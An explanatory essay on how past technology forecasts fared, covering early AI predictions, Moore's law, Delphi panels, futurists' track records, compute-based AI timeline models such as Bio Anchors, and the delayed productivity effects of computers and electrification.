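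Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to Michie's survey and puts the median at fifty years, or 2022. Experts in almost all later surveys up to 2015 expected a shorter wait, usually with a median of 30 to 40 years. Michie's survey offered only about five options, so some people who thought 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody in early AI expected a thinking machine soon.

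The 27% who expected machines to reach adult human intelligence by 1992 were wrong. The next group expected it by 2022 and was also wrong, unless a generous definition of adult human intelligence includes that year's chatbots. The 42% who answered "more than fifty years" could still be right, although that answer is also the easiest to defend.

The survey came 16 years after Dartmouth, and some respondents may have been more optimistic in 1960. But Grace found only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts. The usual picture of the period rests on those eleven, which came from people who volunteered them.

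### Real hype and invented quotations

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. His clearest example is Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life*. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Other researchers supposedly said it would take 15 years.

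Minsky denied saying it, and apparently wrote a long rebuttal at the time. Other parts of the article also give reason to doubt its accuracy. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald." He described Shakey as fit to explore the moon for months, although it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that his team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and so never demonstrated anything for him.

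The quotation shouldn't be scored, though if it were genuine, its ratio would be at least 7, one of the worst in this history. Minsky's own account isn't much better supported. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anything from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that estimate dates from 1981. The range is also so wide that, like Licklider's "10 or 500," it is almost impossible to get wrong.

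### Always twenty years away

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined published predictions of human-level AI and found that forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they wrote. A date like that is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will check it soon, but nobody has shown that forecasters choose it for this reason.

If forecasters habitually say "twenty years", the figure is weak evidence of when machine intelligence will arrive, because they would have given it in any decade. Simon's forecast of 1960 fits the pattern, as do Good's of 1959, 1962 and 1970. But three of those four forecasts come from Good, and the whole collection has the same problem on a larger scale.

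Muehlhauser sorted 65 such forecasts and found that 46, about 70%, came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, co-founded the institute whose contractors assembled the original collection. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, far too few to show what people in the field habitually said.

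Most of Michie's respondents chose more than 20 years, which doesn't fit the pattern. So the pattern may be more typical of people who publish predicted dates than of people who work on AI.

### Why early success did not carry over

The organisers of the Dartmouth conference were well placed to know what computers could do. Besides Minsky and McCarthy, they included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701. In their 1955 proposal, they expected a "significant advance" on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement if ten people worked on them for a summer.

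*AI prediction case study 1*, based on a paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, finds the Dartmouth proposal careful and not obviously overconfident. The Dartmouth researchers had often taken a complicated problem, made a simple model of it and built something that worked, and the problems in the proposal looked similar. Computers could already do mathematics that only highly trained people could manage, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would soon understand sentences, which everybody can do.

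Formal reasoning is hard for people but needs relatively little computation, whereas seeing and moving about take an enormous amount. Researchers later named this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Early forecasters expected the opposite. People don't notice how much work their brains do to recognise a face, so the forecasters had no sense of how difficult it was.

The Logic Theorist's method shows why its success was misleading. According to *Conjoined Twins*, the program treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps. If each point offers ten steps, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and 10<sup>20</sup> twenty-step sequences. Simon and Newell used rules of thumb to discard unpromising branches. If such rules leave two steps at each point, only about a million twenty-step sequences remain.

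Those rules worked surprisingly well on textbook theorems. Newell and Simon tried to extend the approach in a program called the General Problem Solver, but the results were disappointing, because a rule that helps in logic doesn't help with an unrelated problem. Translation is harder still, because nobody can list the permitted steps from a sentence to its meaning or give the machine a definite test of whether it has finished.

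Chess misled people in a similar way. Some early researchers believed that the secret of great chess was also the secret of intelligence generally. But Deep Blue's programmers beat the world champion with methods unlike human thought, and those methods didn't help machines hold a conversation. Someone who in 1957 correctly predicted Deep Blue's victory would still have been wrong to expect general intelligence to come with it.

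*AI prediction case study 1* argues that in 1955 nobody had solid grounds to call these tasks unfeasible. Still, there were two reasons for doubt. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who thought such machines could soon be intelligent had to assume that the brain wasted most of its capacity. The early successes might also have come on the easier problems.

By 1961 Shannon had identified the tasks that were unusually difficult for computers, including pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a job that anyone could describe. That is a good description of the neural networks that eventually did both. He didn't say when such computers would arrive, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at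 all.

Some other sceptics had worse arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube claimed in 1961 that one of Gödel's theorems ruled out machine intelligence, but he never explained why it didn't also rule out human intelligence. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the time in a report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers mostly ignored it, and some who replied misrepresented it.

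An outsider could question the optimists without a theory of intelligence by asking when their predictions would come true. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, that Pierce's view of computers was almost completely false. Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who had admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

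Muehlhauser guesses he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject in those years and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know, because he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years went.

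## Trend lines and expert panels of the 1960s, scored decades later

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky predicted when machine intelligence would arrive without having a quantity that measured progress toward it. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, could count the electronic components that an integrated circuit held on a single piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast what that count would be in 1975.

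Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. In 1965 that number was about 50. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but past a certain number so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again.

### Ten doublings from five points

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The first was a single transistor, or 2<sup>0</sup> components, and the line reached about 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, in 1965. The number of components had doubled every year, so ten more doublings would bring it to 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, which Moore rounded to 65,000.

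Moore also checked whether anyone could build a chip with 65,000 components. Existing methods could fit 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so the chip would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Still, his forecast was rougher than it looks, because his cost curves led him to expect about 1,000 components in 1970, while doubling every year from 50 in 1965 gives 1,600.

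By 1975 the most complex chip on sale was a memory chip with about 32,000 components. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* notes that this meant nine doublings in ten years. Moore's trend line would have reached 32,000 in 1974, so the growth took 10/9, or about 1.1, times as long as forecast.

Five points are very few for a ten-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how quickly the errors of such forecasts grow, using the costs of 53 technologies. They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*. If a forecaster estimates the slope from *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

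*K*<sup>2</sup>(τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from getting the slope wrong, an error that grows every year. If component counts behave the same way, five yearly changes and a ten-year forecast give 30*K*<sup>2</sup>, two-thirds of it from the slope, so Moore was probably a little lucky. Fifty years of data would reduce the total to 12*K*<sup>2</sup>.

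Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in his own trend since 1959 among three causes.

| Cause | Increase in components, 1959–1975 |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | About 20 times |
| Finer lines | About 32 times |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | About 100 times |
| All three together | About 65,000 times |

Moore thought cleverness was nearly exhausted and could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips had almost no empty space left to remove. The other two causes had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling about every 21 months. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

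The doubling time lengthened immediately. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that his calculation had implied this, but he had overruled it because of what he knew as a co-founder of Intel. The company was about to announce a memory chip with four times the capacity and was working on one with 16 times. Neither reached the market, because stray particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored data. Over five years, annual doubling multiplies a number by 32, while the slower rate multiplies it by only 5.7, so relying on his inside knowledge could have made a forecast for 1980 nearly six times too high.

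### Why the line held

Shrinking a transistor made it cheaper and faster and reduced its power use, so engineers seldom had to give up one advantage to get another. Customers kept finding uses for cheaper electronics, and the sales paid for the next round of factories.

Making more chips also taught manufacturers how to make them more cheaply. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies by pretending to stand at earlier dates and forecasting later costs. The best was Wright's law, which dates from 1936 and ties cost to experience. If *Q* is the total number of units ever made, the cost per unit is

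*C* = *aQ*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each technology. Suppose each doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by 20%. If *Q* doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% a year, and nobody looking at a graph of cost against time could tell Wright's law from Moore's. They would come apart if production slowed. Wright's law would then predict a slower fall in cost, whereas someone extending the line by date would expect no change.

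The industry also planned around the trend line. By the 1990s an American trade association was publishing a roadmap of how small chip features should be in each generation, so that makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools could work toward the same sizes. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it. Most forecasts get no such help, so Moore's success is weak evidence that five data points are usually enough for a forecast.

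The planners were much worse at predicting when particular inventions would arrive. They expected chips to be printed with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but were still waiting in 2015. Engineers kept the trend going with stopgaps, such as printing each layer in two passes. A trend that many inventions can sustain is easier to forecast than the arrival of any one of them.

Even so, Moore did not expect the trend to last forever. He reported in 1995 that a production tool had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He calculated that if chip sales kept growing at their usual rate, they would make up about 10% of the world's output by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He offered this as a reason to expect slower growth. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), an article in *Nature*, reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit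 of Moore's law.

Well before that, the number of components had stopped being a good guide to speed. In the early 2000s transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and making them smaller no longer made them both faster and more efficient. Someone who extended Moore's line to 2010 would have got the number of transistors about right, but would have been wrong to assume that each processor would speed up as before.

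Moore's 1965 article also forecast home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. All of them arrived, but he gave no dates for them. He couldn't have derived dates from his graph, because it didn't show how many components a home computer needed or what a household would pay for one.

### Experts by questionnaire

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a research institute in California, tried to forecast the next fifty years by asking experts. Their panels covered six subjects, including automation, space and scientific breakthroughs.

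Gordon and Helmer used the *Delphi method*, which collects opinions in repeated anonymous rounds. Panellists first suggested developments they thought likely. In the next round, they gave a date for each development on the combined list, by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer then sent back a summary of the answers, asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons, and circulated those reasons so that everyone could revise their dates. Working by questionnaire stopped famous or talkative members from dominating the others.

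The method made the panelists' answers converge, but people can move toward agreement either because they have heard a good argument or because they don't want to be the odd one out. The table shows scores for four of the panels' median dates.

| Development | Median forecast | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores linked to banks to check credit | About 1974 | Card terminals in shops from 1979 | 1.5 |
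| Automatic translation with correct grammar | About 1978 | Neural translation, 2016 | 3.7 |
| Controlled fusion power | About 1987 | Not yet | At least 2.7 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | About 1990 | 2023 at the earliest | At least 2.2 |

Four items are too few to judge the whole exercise. Still, the credit check needed only cheaper versions of equipment that engineers already understood, and its predicted date was the closest of the four. Asking several experts and letting them reconsider did not improve the translation forecast much, because none of them knew how to make a machine translate.

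Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener relied on their own judgement. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Some of these predictions look impressive now, such as personal pagers that might become two-way pocket phones. The list also includes programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

In 2002, Richard Albright had a small panel judge Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations. A little under half had happened overall, including about 80% of those in computing and communications but less than half of those in other fields. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and badly overconfident about nearly everything else.

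Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing and communications was already falling steadily in 1967 and kept falling. Kahn and Wiener could assume that equipment only governments and large companies could then afford would reach everyone else. They had no comparable trend to support their predictions about programmed dreams or artificial moons.

This explanation is plausible, but it was found afterwards, and some of the difference may come from how the forecasts were worded. "Pervasive business use of computers" is a modest forecast for 1967 and easier to satisfy than one about the moon. The groups are also small. If there were 20 items on computing and communications, a score of 80% would mean 16 were judged correct, and reversing the verdict on four of those would lower the score to 60%.

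### Grading the futurists

The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the predictions that were old and clear enough to check. Among the futurists with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%.

Ray Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. Kurzweil, an inventor, expects technology in general to improve exponentially. Admirers credit him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147 (86%), but Luu graded the list cited for that claim and got 7%.

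Kurzweil used trend lines too, so trend lines alone don't explain Moore's success. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years every year, and the rise wasn't accelerating. Moore had measured his trend and examined its causes, while Kurzweil started from too high a rate and assumed that medicine would improve the way microchips had.

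Luu found better records among people who knew one industry in detail, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. But he picked these successful forecasters from memory, which risks survivorship bias, and he did all the grading himself. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% partly by betting against other people's bold claims, which shows good judgement but would not have helped anyone foresee the personal computer.

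In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found no firm answer in the research on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to grade and came without probabilities. The studies also seldom measured how difficult the questions were, so a forecaster could score well with easy predictions, such as that people would still drive cars. The evidence is poor, but that doesn't mean long-range forecasting can't work.

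*Futurism's Track Record*, a short post on LessWrong, largely agrees with Branwen that people foresee what is possible better than when it will arrive. It adds that past futurists were often too optimistic about timing and poor at guessing which products would sell. A commenter gives the example of airships, which people imagined centuries before they flew but wrongly expected to capture cities and sink navies. The post is, by its own account, based on impressions rather than a systematic survey.

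### From chips to minds

If computing power is the easiest thing to forecast, it might help predict when machine intelligence will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second, and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or 10<sup>13</sup> a second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

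The hardware came early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a computer from 1,100 Apple machines for around $5 million. It could do about 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second, but it couldn't hold a conversation or fold a shirt. By 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could match that speed. Treating Moravec's dates as point forecasts gives a ratio of about 0.7 for both.

People disagree about whether Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats that date as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that Moravec had given a date only for the hardware, and seemed to expect transformative effects between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found a forecast in Moravec's book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. If that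 is what Moravec meant, it is too early to score his forecast.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a much more elaborate attempt, usually called Bio Anchors. Moravec had considered the computing power needed to run a mind, but Cotra asked how much computation it would take to *train* one, because modern AI systems learn by adjusting themselves over an enormous number of examples. Nobody knew the answer, so she made several estimates from biology and weighted each one.

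| Basis of the estimate | Computations needed for training |
|---|---|
| What a human brain does while growing up | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, learning from short tasks | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> |

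The first figure comes from multiplying a brain's estimated 10<sup>15</sup> computations a second by the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds of childhood and adolescence, which gives 10<sup>24</sup>. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals and 10<sup>5</sup> computations per animal per second. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> computations.

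In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> computations, so 10<sup>33</sup> would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world's annual output. Cotra then estimated how quickly prices would fall, how much more companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. These estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

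### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thought no estimate of this kind could work, because brains and computers use computation differently. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when human-level AI would arrive by asking when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to find methods that made the comparison with biology irrelevant, probably well before 2050.

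Carl Shulman, another AI forecasting researcher, defended the use of hardware to forecast AI progress. He argued that the computing power applied to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware probably explained more of the progress and that forecasters should track it most closely. He thought a good model would also include labour and time.

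Six years after the report, Scott Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Shulman's side had mostly won that argument. AI had improved roughly in line with the computation behind it, and no new method had made the measurement meaningless. But Alexander considers 2052 too late, since most current estimates he sees fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, faults the method. Rough estimates can work well when every guess is reasonable. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But a single guess with no connection to reality can be wrong by any amount. The reply's example is the evolution estimate, which treats every animal as a nematode worm because nematodes are so numerous. Alexander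 responds to such complaints that the highest and lowest estimates cancel, so dropping them hardly changes the result. The reply rejects this defence because a process that accepts the nematode estimate may have produced other bad estimates too.

That is a good reason to distrust the probabilities, but the worms had little to do with the biggest error anyone has found.

### What went wrong in the inputs

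That error was in algorithmic progress. Alexander draws on a review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs with data from the research group Epoch for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. She ignored the growing length of training runs. She also expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient each year.

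Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower because researchers couldn't test directly against that goal, so she chose a halving time of two to three years. Later research suggested that she should have adjusted the other way, since algorithms improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

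A simplified calculation shows how much it mattered. If *g* is the yearly growth factor for computation multiplied by the one for efficiency, getting from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> computations to the equivalent of 10<sup>33</sup> takes 10/log<sub>10</sub>*g* years.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 times | 18 |
| Measured computation, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7 times | 15 |
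| Cotra's computation, measured algorithms | 8.3 times | 11 |
| Both measured | 10.7 times | 10 |

Cotra's full model gave later dates than this, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow eventually. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper, though his main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. Ranges would have given early dates more weight.

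None of this proves the forecast wrong. Nobody can score the 2052 median yet, because AI has not changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Alexander is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, which may also be mistaken. *Contra* is premature too in declaring Yudkowsky right and Cotra wrong.

### The missing threshold

Moore forecast a quantity that anyone could count in 1975. Moravec and Cotra had to forecast both how fast a quantity would grow and how much of it a mind requires, and only their growth forecasts have been tested so far.

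The faster the growth, the less an error in the threshold changes the forecast date. Cotra's lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>. If growth could continue long enough, it would cover that gap in about 31 years at her rate of 3.6 times a year, or about 17 years at 10.7 times a year.

But measuring progress by the computation saved makes sense only if the old method could have achieved the same result with enough computation. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Shulman under Yudkowsky's essay, doubted this for older methods and asked whether chatbots like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

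Christiano's experiments with chess programs suggest that whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the goal. Hardware mattered more for winning the 1995 computer chess championship, because a modern program would have needed about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have made that computing far more than 1,000 times cheaper. Software mattered much more for playing as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs could hardly be scaled up that far at any price.

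Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), safety researchers at Google DeepMind, make a weaker assumption than Cotra did. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. They set no limit on how fast those inputs might grow in calendar time, and find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Their assumption lets them plan for the next few advances, but to predict when powerful AI will arrive, they would also need to know how many advances remain.

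## Computers and productivity: the delay before the economic effect

The last marker of arrival is an effect on the whole economy, which economists usually look for in *labour productivity*, or output per hour of work. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the *New York Times Book Review*, though many writers credit the *New York Review of Books*, which had no issue on that date.

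*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) quotes Solow as saying that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere. Computers were spreading. According to The New York Review of Books, about 40% of businesses in one sample invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80% did so by the 1990s. About a quarter of American workers used a computer in mid-1987.

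The table gives rounded growth rates for American businesses outside farming, using official figures as later revised.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | About 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973–1995 | About 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2004 | About 3% | 23 |
| 2004–2019 | About 1.4% | 50 |

The slowdown looked even worse at the time. Triplett, writing in 1998, put productivity growth at 2.9% a year up to 1973 and 1.1% afterwards. Statisticians later raised the figures for the slow years, partly because in 1999 they began to count business software as investment.

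### Factories and the electric motor

In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David argued that electricity's economic effect had been similarly delayed. Edison's light bulb was about as old in 1900 as the microprocessor was when David wrote. According to David's figures, repeated in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

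In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft. Belts carried the motion to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach. The building needed strong walls to support the shafting, and changing one department could mean stopping the whole plant. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the move from this system to individual motors between 1880 and 1930.

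At first, factory owners changed very little. Some replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others adopted *group drive*, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines. The large gains came with *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and rewire one section while the others kept running.

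In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs, including labour and capital) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The surge began about forty years after the first central power stations, which David dates to 1881.

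Much of the delay had ordinary economic causes. Factories built for steam or water power still worked, and it didn't pay to knock them down. Electricity didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced small local ones. Architects and engineers then had to work out the new layout separately for many kinds of factory.

The surge had other causes besides electric motors. The First World War and two new American laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think that this change and electrification reinforced each other. To predict the surge, a forecaster in 1900 would have had to foresee the war and the immigration laws as well as understand electric motors.

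Britain electrified later than the United States but faster. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914. David and Wright attribute part of the gap with American productivity growth to Britain's weaker management experience and schooling. A country can apparently adopt a technology as widely as another without gaining as much productivity from it.

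### Complementary investment

Economists call electricity and computing *general-purpose technologies* because they have uses in almost every industry and keep improving. To benefit fully from them, a business usually has to make *complementary investments*, such as changing its buildings, software, training and the way it divides up work. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, adds that new laws and ways of thinking are also needed, and expects the whole process to take decades.

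These investments can lower measured productivity before they raise it. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a week, and the company takes four of them off production to redesign the work around its new computers. Output falls to 96 units while paid hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 4%. If the redesign succeeds and all 100 employees return to production, they might make 110 units a week, about 15% more than during the redesign. The national accounts seldom record the four employees' redesign work as an investment, even though all of the gain came from it.

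Not every redesign succeeds. In 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before finishing them.

David thinks the personal computer, despite its success, delayed the reorganisation. Companies started with whatever was organisationally easiest. Employees got word processing, graphics and spreadsheets, while the main records stayed on the mainframe. Many personal computers served largely as terminals for it. People produced better-looking reports, but groups went on working together much as before. David admits that nobody has the figures to show whether companies would have done better another way.

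### How well the comparison fits

Triplett doubted that electricity was a useful guide to computing, because the price of computing had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, while electricity became cheaper only in its fourth decade. Old mills therefore kept their water wheels for a long time, and electricity had a large, delayed effect when they finally converted. Cheap computing replaced mechanical calculators early on, and Triplett thought the remaining uses were worth less and less. He had to wait to use a computer as a graduate student, but by 1998 he had one on his desk that sat idle until he needed it.

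David replied that, by one estimate, the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, not much faster than electricity's 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. He conceded that the two periods were oddly matched. In 1892–1902, which he considered a fairer comparison, the price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year, so Triplett seems to be right about prices.

David found a more striking match in how fast the two technologies spread. The share of factory power supplied by motors attached to individual machines and tools grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. But David's data on computers ended in 1992, and he extrapolated the last five years. Between 1979 and 1992, the share grew from 0.56% to 18.4%, or about 31% a year.

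David and Wright warn that such matches are probably coincidences, and that nobody can predict the future of computing from the curve for electric motors. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that electrification spread faster and more evenly across industries than computing did. Although the comparison is good evidence that a long delay is possible, it is a poor basis for estimating how long the next one will be.

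### Other explanations for the puzzle

Some economists thought that the gains were real but missing from the statistics. More than 70% of private computer investment had gone into trade, finance and other services, where output is hard to measure. A cash machine transaction, for example, costs about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers respond by making about twice as many withdrawals, in smaller amounts, so the bank saves almost nothing. Customers gain convenience, which official output figures largely leave out.

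Triplett agreed that mismeasurement probably hid some of the computer's contribution, but he doubted that it explained the slowdown. The errors would have had to grow sharply after 1973, and he found little evidence that they had. He also distrusted the impression that innovation was speeding up. An average American grocery shop stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Shops added more products after 1972 than in the earlier period, but the number only doubled, after having quadrupled between 1948 and 1972.

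A simpler explanation is that businesses didn't yet have enough computers to affect growth much. The amount a type of capital adds to growth roughly equals its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. David cites the economist Daniel Sichel's estimates for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, adding 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%, adding 0.11 points.

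That adds up to only about a quarter of a point a year, while annual growth had fallen by more than a full point. The calculation shows why computers couldn't have reversed the slowdown, though not what caused it. It is also consistent with the late 1990s, when businesses had far more computers and growth accelerated. In 2000 Sichel and Stephen Oliner attributed about two-thirds of that acceleration to information technology.

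The gains may also have been real but confined to a few industries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* argued that computers' effects showed up only below the level of the whole economy. The economist Arnold Harberger compared widespread growth to yeast and scattered growth to mushrooms. He found the mushroom pattern in the 1970s and 1980s, while David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s, when growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. The McKinsey Global Institute concluded in 2001 that even in the boom of the late 1990s, six industries, including retailing and chip-making, accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration.

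### A boom of about ten years

Hardly anyone recognised the boom when it started, and recognition took roughly five years. David's figures showed output per hour growing by just 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, slower than in the years before. Triplett published his doubts in May 1998, about three years into what economists now treat as the boom. In January 2000 David reported that even optimistic academic economists were still waiting to see whether the improvement would last.

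Pethokoukis thinks the boom made David look prescient, and on the general point it did. But David had not given a date, and the date implied by the comparison with electricity depends on the starting point. Factory productivity took off about 39 years after the first power stations. Counting 39 years from the microprocessor, David's own starting point, gives about 2010, but the surge came after some 25 years, 0.6 times as long as electricity took. Counting from the first commercial computers of 1951 gives 1990, and the surge came after 44 years, 1.1 times as long as electricity took.

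The rise in productivity growth was also short. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls its early end disappointing and asks whether computing produced gains for only ten years. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is valuable but much less than people expected of a revolution. Krugman adds that the much longer boom after the Second World War didn't depend on radical new technologies.

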